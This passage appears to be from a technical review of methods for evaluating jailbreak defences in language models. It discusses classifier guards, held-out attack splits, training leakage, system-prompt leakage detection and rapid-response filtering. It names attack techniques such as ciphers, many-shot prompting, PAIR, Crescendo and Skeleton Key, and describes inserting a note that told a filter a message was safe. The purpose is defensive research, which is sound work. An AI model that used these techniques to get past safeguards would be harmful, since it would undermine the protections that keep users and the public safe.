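To test for wrongful refusals on the same subject, Sharma and colleagues used a language model to pick 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public archive of real chats. The guarded model refused 3.6% by itself, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the 0.38 percentage points they added on general traffic. Some of the refusals may have been correct, because the selection prompt covered only whether a conversation was about chemistry, not whether it was harmless.

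When a classifier blocks a harmless prompt because of its form, the tester must first decide whether to count that as an error. Anthropic trained its input classifier to block any attempt to set up coded communication, whatever the message says. If a user teaches the model a cipher to discuss bread and the classifier blocks them, it is working as designed, but the user still loses a legitimate conversation. It makes sense to report such cases separately from ordinary mistakes.

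Harmless questions on dangerous subjects are also hard to label. For their bug-bounty system, Sharma and colleagues trained the classifiers partly on generated questions like the one about international law. They left this data out of the later classifiers' training because some of the supposedly harmless questions were too close to the forbidden categories. A test set with the same problem would count correct refusals as errors, so people should check its labels.

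The prompts used to set a threshold should be different from those used to measure the refusals it causes. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their dataset while staying within fixed limits on WildChat and on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. They then measured refusals on separate Claude.ai traffic. Choosing thresholds on the same attack dataset that measures robustness could overstate robustness, though probably only slightly, since there are just two thresholds to adjust and thousands of attacks.

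Measuring a low false-positive rate requires a large sample. The 0.38-point increase on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations amounts to 19 conversations. Even if a defence flagged none of 1,000 harmless prompts, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.3%. On a service that handles a million messages a day, that would mean 3,000 wrongly blocked messages daily.

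## What it means to hold attacks out

A classifier trained on requests in Base64 and Swahili should get better at blocking such requests. If the test contains only those two transformations, a high score may mean only that the classifier memorised its training examples. The score is weak evidence that the classifier would block requests in Morse code or Zulu. Testers therefore withhold some attacks from training and use them only in the test. The meaning of the score then depends on the rule for choosing those attacks.

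The problem is worst for defences trained with augmentation, because their developers try to cover as many transformations as they can. Sharma and colleagues, for example, used translations and rewritten requests in both their training data and their attack dataset, so a test on the whole dataset would have included transformations already used in training.

### Levels of novelty

Suppose the training data contains questions about bread written in a Caesar cipher with a shift of 3, in Base64 and in Swahili, and other questions about bread asked inside a persona. A test attack can differ from this data in at least six ways, listed roughly in order of distance from it.

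| What is new in the test | Example | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| The request | A question about pastry, with the same shift of 3 | The defence recognises the attack on other questions |
| A parameter | A shift of 7 | It recognises the cipher at other settings |
| The combination | A persona and a shift of 3 together | It handles new arrangements of known parts |
| The primitive | Morse code | It covers other techniques of the same kind |
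| The family | Many-shot prompting | It covers a different mechanism |
| The date | Every attack published after developers froze the training data | It would have resisted what attackers did next |

An attack that is less like the training attacks is not always harder to catch. Many-shot prompting would be a new family for this classifier, yet it leaves the harmful question in plain words. Applying one known cipher after another is only a new combination, but a classifier that can decode each cipher separately may fail to decode the result.

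Holding attacks out at one level doesn't hold them out at another. Putting the same bread questions into Morse code, for example, makes the primitive new but not the requests. A tester who wants to make claims about both new primitives and new requests has to hold out both.

The line between a primitive and a family depends on the tester's inventory. Peng and colleagues put Caesar ciphers and ASCII codes in the training set and Morse code in the test set. They called Morse an unseen variant of one strategy, but it would count as a new primitive in another inventory.

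A cut-off date avoids this problem, because nobody has to decide which attacks are different enough. But a paper published after the date may describe an old trick, or one that forum users had shared for months. The language model that a classifier is built on may also have learned from text written after the cut-off. The date therefore has to be later than the newest data in any part of the defence.

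### Four ways to split a toy dataset

For example, a tester might have six transformations, four supporting primitives and ten requests. Pairing every transformation with every supporting primitive gives 24 variants, and applying each variant to every request gives 6 × 4 × 10 = 240 prompts. The transformation changes only the request, and the supporting primitive stays in plain English around it.

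| Split | Training prompts | Test prompts | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 200 | 40 | Only the match between a variant and a request |
| One pairing withheld | 230 | 10 | The combination |
| One transformation withheld | 200 | 40 | The transformation |
| One transformation and one supporting primitive withheld | 150 | 10 | Both parts |

The random split tests almost nothing new, because on average seven or eight of the nine other prompts that use the same variant as a test prompt are in the training set. The chance that a random split holds out every prompt for even one variant is about one in seven million.

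Withholding one transformation removes all 40 of its prompts from the classifier's training data. Each of those prompts still contains a supporting primitive that appears 50 times in that data.

In the last row, the test uses only the 10 prompts that combine the withheld transformation with the withheld supporting primitive. Another 80 prompts contain just one of the withheld parts. The tester must keep these out of training too, but can use them as separate tests. Of these, 30 combine the withheld transformation with familiar supporting primitives, and 50 combine the withheld supporting primitive with familiar transformations.

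Suppose a classifier has learned only to recognise the wording of the four supporting primitives. It scores 100% on the first three splits and 0% on the last. A tester who withheld only a transformation would conclude that the classifier generalises to new transformations, although it ignores transformations entirely.

Other shortcuts pass all four splits. A classifier that flags any text that isn't plain English scores 100% on each of them, and the tester can expose it only by including harmless prompts in the same forms. A classifier that recognises the ten requests in any form also scores 100%, and catching it requires new requests as well. If the tester withholds five of the ten requests along with both parts, 75 prompts remain for training and five for the test.

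Strict splits leave few prompts for testing, so their results are imprecise. If a classifier blocks all ten prompts in the last split, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence limit. Repeating the test for all 24 pairings gives a more precise estimate because it covers all 240 prompts, but it requires training 24 classifiers.

The second and fourth rows can use the same ten test prompts. The prompts test a new combination if the training data contains both primitives separately, and two new primitives if it contains neither. Whether a published test set is held out therefore depends on the training data, so readers need to know what that data contained.

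### Anthropic's held-out subset

Sharma and colleagues dealt with the overlap in their own data by building a subset of 5,681 attempts that used "primitives and transformations absent from the training augmentation pipeline". Some were entirely new jailbreaks, and others were designed to get past a system guarded by classifiers. The second kind matters because most published jailbreaks target refusal training, which means they may persuade the model but leave the harmful subject obvious to a filter.

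On the scale above, this is a test of new primitives, and perhaps of new families for some of the new jailbreaks. It doesn't test new subjects, because all the attempts concern the same ten chemical-weapons questions as the rest of the dataset, and the researchers generated the training data to cover that field.

It is unclear from the description whether every part of each attack was new. An attack that combines an unseen cipher with a familiar role-play uses a primitive absent from training, but a classifier that had learned the role-play could block it without handling the cipher. In the toy dataset, 40 prompts contain at least one unseen primitive, and only 10 of those contain no familiar ones.

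It is also unclear which prompts were used to measure the fall in attack success from 86% to 4.4%. The paper calls them held-out jailbreaks, but Anthropic's announcement describes 10,000 generated prompts, including many of the most effective known attacks. If those 10,000 are the full dataset and the 5,681 are part of it, the remaining 43% or so shared techniques with the training data.

Despite this uncertainty, the classifiers would have stopped most of the held-out attacks. A rate of 4.4% on 10,000 prompts is 440 successful attacks. Even if all 440 came from the held-out part, the success rate there would be 440/5,681, or 7.7%.

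The output classifiers did better on the held-out set than on familiar attacks, although a harder test should have made them do worse. Sharma and colleagues give two likely reasons. They chose the held-out attacks by how the prompt had been changed, but an output classifier reads only the reply, and the replies may have resembled those in its training data. Early experiments also suggested that the held-out set contained more jailbreaks that made the model's answers worse, and poor answers may look more suspicious.

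The "held-out" label therefore fits the input classifier much better than the output classifier. To test the output classifier in the same way, a developer would have to withhold forms of reply, such as answers in a particular cipher or written as a play. Input classifiers did show a gap between familiar and held-out attacks, which was smaller for larger classifiers.

Even the input classifier could block a new cipher without decoding it, because Anthropic trained it to block coded communication whatever the content. Its instructions also covered any conversation too obfuscated to follow. This protection is useful, but a blocked cipher shows only that the classifier detected obfuscation, not that it can recognise chemical-weapons questions in unfamiliar forms. Testing it on harmless questions in the withheld ciphers would show whether it blocks them for the obfuscation alone.

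A defence that does well on average against withheld ciphers can still fail against a particular new one. According to Anthropic's announcement, ciphers and encodings were among the most successful ways around the output classifier in the public demonstration of February 2025, which used the same method of defence.

### How information about the test leaks into training

Removing the withheld primitives from the training data prevents only the most obvious leakage. Information about the test can still reach a defence through the requests, similar attacks, the model that wrote the prompts, and pretraining.

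If the same requests appear in training and in the test, a classifier can score well by recognising the requests rather than the attacks. Peng and colleagues avoided this by using different requests for training and for each of their two test sets. The risk for Anthropic's classifiers is harder to judge. They are supposed to recognise questions about chemical weapons, so their score would be misleading only if they had learned the ten test questions specifically. Running the same attacks on ten new questions would show whether they had.

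Overlapping requests are easy to miss when datasets borrow from the same public lists. The attack set that Tehabsim and colleagues rebuilt takes most of its requests from AdvBench. The MTK detector scores a prompt by comparing it with a bank of reference prompts, 100 of which also come from AdvBench. Up to 100 of the 850 test requests could therefore also be in the reference bank in plain form. A search for identical prompts would not find this overlap because the test versions add a template and a suffix to each request, so the tester has to compare the base requests.

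A withheld attack can also be a weak test of a defence if training includes its close relatives. Atbash, which reverses the alphabet, replaces each letter with a fixed other letter, as a Caesar cipher does. If training includes several Caesar shifts, withholding Atbash tests little more than whether the defence handles a new letter mapping.

To measure how much training on a related attack helps a defence catch the held-out one, a tester can remove the related attack from training too. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of Atbash prompts when its training data includes Caesar ciphers, and 60% when it doesn't. The 95% result supports a claim about letter substitution, which may be useful because attackers also adapt known ciphers. The 60% result is a better guide to how the classifier would handle ciphers unrelated to any in its training data.

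If one language model writes the attacks for both training and testing, a classifier may also learn to recognise that model's style. Sharma and colleagues used a helpful-only model to write both questions and replies for training. If the same model, or a close relative, also wrote some of the held-out attacks, part of the classifier's score could come from recognising the style. The simplest check is to have people, or another company's model, rewrite each held-out attack. The tester can also have the original model write harmless prompts in the same style and see how many the classifier blocks.

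Splitting the fine-tuning data doesn't control what the underlying model learned in pretraining. Sharma and colleagues built their later classifiers from the pretraining-only version of Claude 3.5 Haiku and took some of their attacks from published research. The pretraining data may have included descriptions of those attacks, along with explanations of every common cipher, so the model may already have known about attacks that were new to the fine-tuning. That knowledge helps the classifier against today's attacks, but it can't include attacks that nobody has yet described. Measuring how much difference this makes requires attacks published after the model's pretraining.

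### Thresholds and repeated testing

The choice of thresholds can leak information too. Sharma and colleagues chose theirs on their own attack dataset, subject to three limits on wrongly blocked prompts:

- an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on WildChat conversations with several turns;
- a rate of at most 5% on single WildChat messages;
- an increase of at most 5 points on OR-Bench.

The researchers describe the held-out subset as part of building that dataset and do not say they excluded it when choosing thresholds, so they may have used the held-out attacks to help set the thresholds they later tested on those attacks.

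An invented example shows how this could matter. Three pairs of thresholds all meet the limits on harmless prompts.

| Threshold pair | Familiar attacks caught | Held-out attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 86% |
| B | 95% | 90% |
| C | 94% | 93% |

A developer who looks only at familiar attacks picks A and reports 86% on the held-out attacks. If the developer looks at the held-out attacks when choosing from the same classifiers, they pick C and report 93%. C may be the better choice, but its 93% no longer estimates performance on attacks the developer has never seen, because the developer chose C for its success on these ones.

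The real effect was probably much smaller than in this example. The greater risk is that the pair suits these attacks and not others. The two classifiers share one allowance for wrongly blocked prompts, so making one stricter usually means making the other more lenient. If the held-out attacks were unusually easy for the output classifier to catch, the division of the allowance that works best against them could work poorly against replies in code, which an output classifier may not be able to read.

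A developer can avoid the problem by choosing thresholds on familiar attacks and running the held-out set afterwards. A developer can also choose thresholds without using any attacks, as Peng and colleagues did when they set their fine-tuned classifier's threshold to keep the system's refusal rate unchanged.

Developers can use test results to make many choices besides setting thresholds. Sharma and colleagues recommend using a set of combined jailbreaks for "hill climbing", or repeatedly changing a system and keeping the changes that raise its score. They also advise updating the written list of permitted and forbidden topics when evaluations expose a weakness. They filtered weak attacks out of their own training data in response to a drop in their automated evaluation scores.

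This is sensible engineering, but every decision of this kind passes some information from the test to the defence. After enough of these decisions, a set of attacks can shape a classifier without appearing in its training data. The usual solution is to keep two sets of withheld attacks. Developers use one as often as they like while building the system, and run the other once, after they have finalised the whole system.

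Anthropic's dataset included new attacks found by red teaming a prototype. These may be harder than average to block, because they had already beaten a similar classifier. But developers who have seen an attack work can fix that weakness before the final test. The test could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often attacks from strangers would succeed.

### Leaving out a whole family

In leave-one-family-out testing, a tester trains a defence on every family of attacks except one, tests it on the missing family, and repeats this until each family has been left out once. The method is attractive because it uses all the data and produces a separate score for each family.

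It can also produce misleadingly high scores. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, describe AdvGuard, which detects users trying to extract an application's hidden system prompt. The testing method is the same, but the attacker's goal differs from that of a jailbreak, and the researchers warn that success at one does not establish success at the other.

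AdvGuard links each message in a session to the most similar earlier message, if the two are similar enough. The links form a graph, and a neural network classifies the graph as an attack or as harmless. Nayan and colleagues used four families of attack: repeated paraphrasing, queries found by optimisation, an attacking agent trained by reinforcement learning, and random mutation of prompts. In each round they left one family out of training, and used about 8,000 graphs for training and 2,000 for testing. In every round, AdvGuard detected at least 99.9% of the graphs from the left-out family and flagged no harmless ones.

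Those figures could mean either that AdvGuard generalises almost perfectly to new families or that the families hardly differ in the information the neural network receives. The network receives the pattern of links and their strengths, but not the text of the messages. All four methods send many similar queries, so a held-out family may produce graphs like those the network was trained on, even though it words its queries differently.

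Another result in the same paper supports this explanation. Before its neural network runs, AdvGuard applies a standard statistical outlier test to find groups of messages with unusually high total similarity. This test doesn't learn from examples of attacks, yet it caught 99.7% to 99.9% of attacks mixed into ordinary conversations when the researchers compared possible filters. If a test that needs no attack examples catches nearly every attack, which family is missing from the network's training data makes little difference.

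The harmless prompts in the test were also familiar, because Nayan and colleagues drew them from the same pool as the harmless training prompts, though they used different prompts for each. AdvGuard made more mistakes on harmless traffic from other sources. It wrongly flagged 3.4% of harmless queries when they mixed all four families into conversations from WildChat, and 0.1% when they used another collection of conversations. Changing the source of harmless prompts mattered more than leaving out a family.

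AdvGuard also did worse in some tests that held out no attack family than in the leave-one-family-out test. In streams that mixed one family of attacks with harmless queries, it detected between 91.1% and 100% of the attack queries. The comparison is rough because these results are scored by query and the leave-one-family-out results by graph. But when a defence scores higher on unseen attacks than on familiar ones, the most likely reason is that the test with unseen attacks was easier. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's output classifiers.

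AdvGuard's tests used equal numbers of attacks and harmless graphs, which makes its record look better than it would be in use. Each test contained about 1,000 harmless graphs, too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 0.3%. If one session in a thousand were an attack, that rate would produce about three false alarms for every real attack.

Finally, four families are a small sample. Thousands of graphs give a precise score for each family, but they can't say much about a fifth. If k families, chosen at random from all those that attackers might use, are all detected, the 95% upper limit on the share of families that would escape is

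$$1-0.05^{1/k}$$

The limit is 53% with four families, 26% with ten and 6% with fifty. Even these limits may be optimistic, because researchers tend to study well-known attacks, so real families are not a random sample. The same formula applies to withheld primitives, so the number of distinct primitives in Anthropic's subset matters more for this purpose than its 5,681 attempts.

An average over families can also hide a complete failure on one of them. Tehabsim and colleagues trained a linear probe on harmless prompts and plain harmful requests, then tested it on twelve families of jailbreaks, so every family was new to it. Across the detectors they studied, some families had a high AUROC but a low detection rate at a realistic threshold. This can happen when every attack in a family scores higher than 95% of harmless prompts but lower than the other 5%. The AUROC is then 95%, but a threshold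 that flags only 1% of harmless prompts catches none of the attacks.

They also found that the choice of reference prompts could substantially change a detector's results, and that better detection of one family could mean worse detection of others. They therefore recommend reporting each family's detection rate at a stated, low false-positive rate, and checking how much it varies across different draws of the reference data. In a leave-one-family-out test, this means repeating each round with several random samples of the remaining families. Running a simple baseline, such as a count of similar messages, through the same rounds would also show whether the held-out family was ever hard to detect.

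## Does training on many combinations protect against unseen ones?

A developer cannot train a defence on attacks that nobody has invented yet. Training it on many combinations of known primitives could still protect against them if three claims are true:

1. New jailbreaks mostly recombine techniques from earlier ones.
2. A defence can learn those techniques instead of memorising the prompts that contain them.
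3. What it learns carries over to combinations missing from its training data.

Techniques that do little separately can work well together, so showing that attackers reuse old techniques would not be enough to show that a defence trained on many combinations will resist unseen ones. In the CipherChat tests on GPT-4, harmful examples and ASCII codes each did almost nothing alone, but together they made most replies unsafe. A defence that had learned to resist each technique separately might still have failed against the pair.

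### Whether new jailbreaks reuse old techniques

Dabas and colleagues call the claim about recombination the "Adversarial Déjà Vu" hypothesis. To test it, they gathered 32 attack papers from November 2022 to November 2024. An automated pipeline extracted 16,901 skills from the papers' jailbreak prompts. A skill is a single tactic, such as presenting a request as academic work. The pipeline then compressed the skills into a dictionary of about 397 primitives, and language models wrote a description of each.

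The compression relies on sparse dictionary learning, which approximates every item in a large collection as a weighted sum of a few reusable parts. Each skill first has to become a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that skills with similar meanings have similar vectors. Given the vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the standard method looks for a dictionary D, whose columns are the primitives, and a set of weights $a_i$ for each skill that together minimise

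$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\lVert x_i-Da_i\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert a_i\rVert_1\right)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and it pushes most weights to exactly zero. A higher λ gives fewer active primitives and a worse fit. The method also limits the length of the primitives' vectors, because otherwise it could shrink the weights by lengthening the vectors.

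Suppose a dictionary has three primitives: a persona (1, 0, 0), a claim of authority (0, 1, 0) and a demand for a table (0, 0, 1). A new skill, posing as a bakery inspector, has the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0.05). With λ = 0.2, the best weights are 0.5, 0.7 and 0. The method describes the skill as part persona and part authority. It leaves out the slight resemblance to a demand for a table because including it would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the reconstruction error.

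Dabas and colleagues built their dictionary from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and used it to reconstruct the skills in later attacks. They needed about five to seven primitives per skill on average, so an attack that uses several skills may need more. As the dictionary covered more attacks, a score for how well it explained the later skills rose, then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4, apparently out of 5.

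Dabas and colleagues report a compression of about 35 times, but 16,901 skills divided by 397 is about 43. The numbers would agree if about 13,900 of the skills came from before the cut-off and the rest from the later attacks.

The later attacks span only about three months, from mid-August to November 2024. Researchers in that period were probably still building on the same recent papers, so the result is weak evidence about how well the defence would handle attacks published in 2026.

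The reconstruction also has a lot of freedom, since there are about five trillion ways to choose six primitives from 397, even before setting their weights. The dictionary might therefore also reconstruct tactics that have nothing to do with jailbreaks. A useful control would be to run the reconstruction on tactics from sales training or ordinary writing advice. The jailbreak result would be impressive if those tactics needed twelve primitives and scored 2, but it would mean very little if they needed six and scored 4.

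Another weakness is the reliance on a language model's descriptions. A model asked to describe an unfamiliar trick will tend to use familiar words, which makes the trick look like a mixture of old ones. For example, a model could accurately describe many-shot prompting as "invented examples of an assistant complying", which also describes few-shot priming. The dictionary would then count many-shot prompting as nothing new, even though refusal training that stopped prompts with five examples failed against prompts with hundreds.

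Having people or an unrelated model repeat the extraction would show how much the results depend on one model's vocabulary. A better test would be to build attacks from the older primitives and check whether they succeed on the same models and requests as the later attacks. If they did, the older primitives would have reproduced the later attacks' effects, not just a model's descriptions of them.

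Some attacks fit this method badly. A GCG suffix contains no tactic a reader could name. An attack can also depend on where its text appears, such as in a tool result, or on how many times the attacker sends it. A survey of papers also leaves out any attack its inventor kept private.

Dabas and colleagues interpret the levelling-off as a sign that later attacks contained less and less that was new. But a score that stops rising below its maximum could also mean that the dictionary can't capture part of each new skill, however many attacks it covers. The hypothesis is plausible for tactics that work through wording, but this study provides little evidence about other kinds of attack.

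### Training on combinations of skills

If attackers mostly recombine known skills, a developer can train a model on such combinations before attackers try them. Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), by Dabas and colleagues, fine-tunes a model on requests that combine several primitives instead of on copies of published attacks. One example combines a request for executable code with a story that gives the user authority. In a harmless version, a user presented as the head baker would ask for a program that prints the sourdough recipe.

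Training can cover only a sample of the possible combinations. The 397 primitives form 78,606 pairs and about 80 billion sets of five. ASCoT therefore works only if a model can generalise from the combinations in its training to unseen ones.

The researchers tested ASCoT on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B. They report that it substantially improved resistance to unseen attacks, including attacks spread over several turns, while keeping refusals of harmless requests low. They also compared an ASCoT model with two commercial reasoning models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini. The ASCoT model resisted most families of attack better than o4-mini did, and refused harmless requests about as often.

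That comparison is encouraging for such a small model, but a small model can also resist an attack because it fails to understand it. Checking for this would require applying the same combinations to harmless questions with known answers, such as the questions about bread. If the ASCoT model answered these correctly and refused only the harmful ones, it would have learned to tell them apart. The test would also show whether the model refuses anything that looks like a jailbreak, which an over-refusal test on plainly worded questions could miss.

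The range of skills covered in the training data also mattered, not just the number of examples. This supports the idea that a model learns something from varied examples that it would not learn from more examples alone.

The other finding is that models needed training on deeper combinations, with more skills in each prompt, to resist more complex attacks. Training on single skills apparently does not teach a model to recognise every mixture of them, so a developer who trains on pairs should not assume the model is protected against combinations of five.

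### Varied training data for classifiers

In earlier preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler kind of attack training, fine-tuning models to refuse the attacks that red teamers had used successfully. The refusals did not carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to code, which was one reason the team turned to classifiers. ASCoT also fine-tunes the model itself, so its better results may come from its wider range of training attacks, although the two projects used different models and tests.

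The classifiers' training data was also varied, with translations, paraphrases, changes of system prompt, known jailbreak techniques, and combinations of all these. The finished classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by an estimated 23.7%. No single transformation got answers to all ten test questions, which is some evidence against a universal jailbreak among those tested.

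The fall from 86% to 4.4% shows that the classifiers work, but not that varied training is the reason. Their base model, the amount of data and the written list of harmful topics also changed the result. To isolate the effect of variety, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with different numbers of transformations and measured the share of attacks each caught, on the full dataset and on the held-out attacks. They fixed the false-positive rate so that a classifier could not improve its score just by blocking more of everything.

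More transformations generally made the classifiers more robust. This experiment used only a quarter of the relative amount of training text, so it doesn't measure how much variety helps a classifier trained on the full amount. It also didn't compare classifiers trained on combinations with classifiers trained on the same transformations one at a time. The result supports training on varied transformations, but doesn't show that combining them adds to the benefit.

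Variety was only one of the things that helped. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data and found that larger ones were consistently more robust. In another experiment, more training data produced substantial gains. The experiments tested variety, classifier size and amount of data separately, so they don't directly show which would give a developer with a fixed budget the most protection.

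The results on held-out attacks are clearer evidence about the input classifier than about the output classifier. The researchers chose those attacks for what was new in the prompt, but the output classifier receives only the reply, so it cannot catch a new attack by recognising the technique in the prompt.

Other experiments suggest that it was very important for the classifiers to learn the boundary between harmful and harmless subjects. Adding synthetic examples of harmless topics improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the training data already contained a fixed pool of harmless text. A classifier that makes fewer mistakes on harmless questions can use a stricter threshold and catch more attacks for the same number of wrongful refusals. The classifiers also got worse when the researchers removed any one of three kinds of example: harmful requests outside chemistry, harmless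 chemistry, and harmless requests on other subjects. Classifiers don't learn about jailbreak techniques as such from any of these examples.

### Learning from a single example

Peng and colleagues studied a different use of varied training data, in which a developer watches for successful jailbreaks and quickly retrains the defence on them rather than trying to anticipate every attack. Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, measures how well this works when the developer has seen only a few examples. It assumes that the developer can detect a successful jailbreak after the model has replied, for instance through a review too slow for a live conversation.

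The benchmark has six attack strategies. The defence is given examples of one version of each strategy but not of an altered version, to imitate an attacker who adjusts a method after the developer blocks it.

| Strategy | Seen version | Altered version | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A model repeatedly rewrites the request | Some words also translated, misspelled or broken up | The combination |
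| ReNeLLM | The request sits inside a table or program to complete | It sits inside a paragraph to complete | The setting |
| Skeleton Key | The model should add a warning instead of refusing | It should also begin with an agreeable phrase | A primitive |
| Many-shot | An invented dialogue of compliance | More shots | A parameter |
| Crescendo | A conversation gradually escalates | The user's messages are in Base64 or leetspeak | A primitive |
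| Cipher | The request is in a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes | It is in Morse code | A primitive |

Leetspeak replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols. The PAIR row is the closest to a pure test of recombination, because ReNeLLM's seen version already translates, misspells and breaks up words. The defence has therefore seen both parts of the altered PAIR attack, but not together. An average over all six strategies combines this case with cases that involve new primitives and longer prompts, so it does not measure recombination alone.

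Peng and colleagues ran every strategy on 100 harmful requests for each of three sets (training, seen attacks and altered attacks). The targets were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each behind the input filter Llama Guard 2. Ordinary many-shot prompts never got past this filter, so the researchers added a note to each example telling the filter that the message was safe.

The main tool is *jailbreak proliferation*, in which a language model turns one observed attack into many similar ones. The model summarises the strategy, then writes a new prompt that uses it to ask for something else. For each strategy, the researchers made 1,000 such attempts with Llama 3.1 70B and gave the results to five defences, along with harmless messages from WildChat:

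- a list of text patterns, written by a language model, that match known attacks;
- a simple classifier trained on embeddings, which are vectors that represent a prompt's meaning;
- the original filter, given the five most similar known attacks as examples;
- the original filter, fine-tuned on the attacks and the harmless messages;
- a reminder of the model's principles, added to the end of the user's prompt.

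The fine-tuned filter did best. Its protection carried over to altered attacks, but these were much more likely to get through than seen ones. After one example of each strategy, the filter cut the success rate by an average of 99.6% on seen attacks and 93.6% on altered ones. If 1,000 attacks of each kind had succeeded before, about 4 seen attacks and 64 altered ones would succeed afterwards.

The text patterns can match only wording, not the strategy behind it, yet they cut the success of seen attacks by a factor of more than 15. On altered attacks, they got worse by much more than the fine-tuned filter did. A defence can therefore score well on seen attacks without having learned a technique, so altered attacks are a better test of whether it has.

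Proliferation accounted for much of the fine-tuned filter's success. The filter's average ASR across seen and altered attacks was 12% with one example per strategy and no proliferation, and about 1.3% with the maximum number of generated attacks. The researchers repeated the smaller datasets until they were as large as the full one, so the improvement came from more varied examples and not just more training. Using the strongest model for proliferation instead of the weakest lowered the filter's ASR by about 40%, though not every stronger model did better than the next weakest.

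However, proliferation keeps a known strategy but changes both the wording of the attack and the harmful request, and the thousand prompts cover many kinds of harm. The filter could have improved because it learned the strategy, because it learned more about harmful requests, or for both reasons. Applying one strategy to many requests, and then many strategies to one request, would help separate these effects.

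Some generated prompts also no longer contained the intended harmful request. In one published example, a supposed request for a bomb had become a request for a device to warn a community about emergencies. Such prompts are labelled as attacks in the training data, and enough of them would train a filter to block a harmless question merely because it is written as a jailbreak.

All five defences increased refusals of harmless WildChat messages, although Peng and colleagues judged the increases acceptable. The fine-tuned filter added the fewest refusals. This may be partly because its harmless training examples also came from WildChat, while the original filter had probably not trained on that collection. A filter could do well on this benchmark by learning to recognise WildChat messages and blocking everything else. Testing it on harmless questions written in Morse code, or placed inside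 a table to complete, would show whether it does this.

The benchmark gives the defence at least one example of every strategy. It therefore measures how well protection against a known attack extends to modified versions of it, but doesn't test the defence against strategies the developer has never seen.

### Recognising the harm instead of the attack

All these results may instead arise because defences recognise harmful content whatever attack surrounds it, without learning the attack techniques. Training on many attacks would then help mainly by providing more examples of harmful requests, or by making the defence ignore irrelevant wording.

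*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. Its defence adjusts a language model's attention heads, which carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, but learns to strengthen or weaken 20% of the heads while the model reads a prompt, multiplying the output of each by a factor between one-fifth and five.

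The training set has only 30 examples, 15 harmful and 15 harmless. In the main experiment, the harmful examples were five plain requests, five human-written jailbreaks and five GCG attacks. The researchers then repeated the training with all 15 harmful examples from one of these groups. They tested every version on 2,115 unseen harmful prompts in nine categories, one of which was plain requests. The figures are averages over five open models.

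| Harmful training examples | Harmful prompts rejected | Ordinary harmless requests answered | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% |
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| GCG attacks only | 97.2% | 98.0% | 11.4% |
| A mixture of all three | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |

The look-alikes are harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to shoot a goal in football. The columns for harmless requests are essential because a defence can reject attacks by rejecting nearly everything. When Obidov and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of each model on the same small mixture, the models rejected 96.1% of harmful prompts but answered only 24.6% of ordinary harmless requests.

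Training on plain requests alone did almost as well as training on the mixture. The gap, 0.14 points before rounding, is no larger than the change from repeating the mixed training with other random seeds. A defence whose own training included no jailbreaks therefore blocked most of them. The fifteen examples probably strengthened the link between the model's existing ability to recognise harm and its tendency to refuse, since so few examples could hardly teach a model what is harmful in general. The refusals used in training also followed the model's own style, which makes this explanation more likely.

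The choice of attacks made this result easier to achieve. Six of the nine categories use optimised strings, which generally leave the harmful request in plain words, and a seventh contains no attack. None of the nine uses a cipher, a translation or many-shot prompting. The test shows that recognising harmful requests can be a sufficient defence when they are easy to read.

The results for PAIR, which rewrites the request itself, better support the idea that models learn techniques. PAIR prompts succeeded 51% of the time on the original models, 6.2% after training on plain requests, 7.7% after training on GCG attacks, and 1.5% after training on human-written jailbreaks. Training on jailbreaks written in ordinary language apparently helped models resist other attacks in ordinary language. More than half of the improvement over training on plain requests came from one model, DeepSeek 7B, so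 the effect may be smaller in other models.

Evidence from ciphers also suggests that being able to read an attack matters more than having trained on it. In the probe study described earlier, detectors did little better than guessing on ciphers until the model learned to read them, after which the detectors were almost as accurate as on plain text. The detectors needed no retraining, so they had evidently learned something about harmful content that carried over to a new form.

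However, a defence that recognises plain harm does not always recognise harm in a jailbreak. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, which included a probe trained without any jailbreaks, some attack families had low detection rates at a realistic threshold. Training on examples of those families might have helped, as training on human-written jailbreaks did against PAIR.

The two explanations predict different mistakes, so a tester can tell them apart.

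| Test prompt | A defence that recognises only harm | A defence that recognises only techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Blocks it | Allows it |
| Harmful request in a new but readable disguise | Blocks it | Allows it |
| Harmful request in a known cipher it cannot decode | Allows it | Blocks it |
| Harmless request in the form of a known attack | Allows it | Blocks it |

Real defences are probably a mixture. Anthropic's input classifier, for example, looks for chemical-weapons questions and also blocks any attempt to set up coded communication.

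A fair comparison would train four versions of one defence on the same number of examples. Two would be trained only on plain requests, one with few harmful subjects and one with many. The other two would be trained on the same subjects, with varied combinations of primitives applied to both the harmful and the harmless examples. If the two versions trained on many subjects did equally well on unseen combinations, training on combinations would have added little. If the one trained on combinations did better without refusing more harmless requests disguised in the same ways, that would be good evidence that it had learned something useful about the techniques.

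## From held-out tests to attackers who adapt

A defence that has learned to handle unseen combinations may have faced only a held-out set of attacks, fixed before the test began. An attacker, however, chooses each attempt after seeing how the last one failed, and can keep using whatever works.

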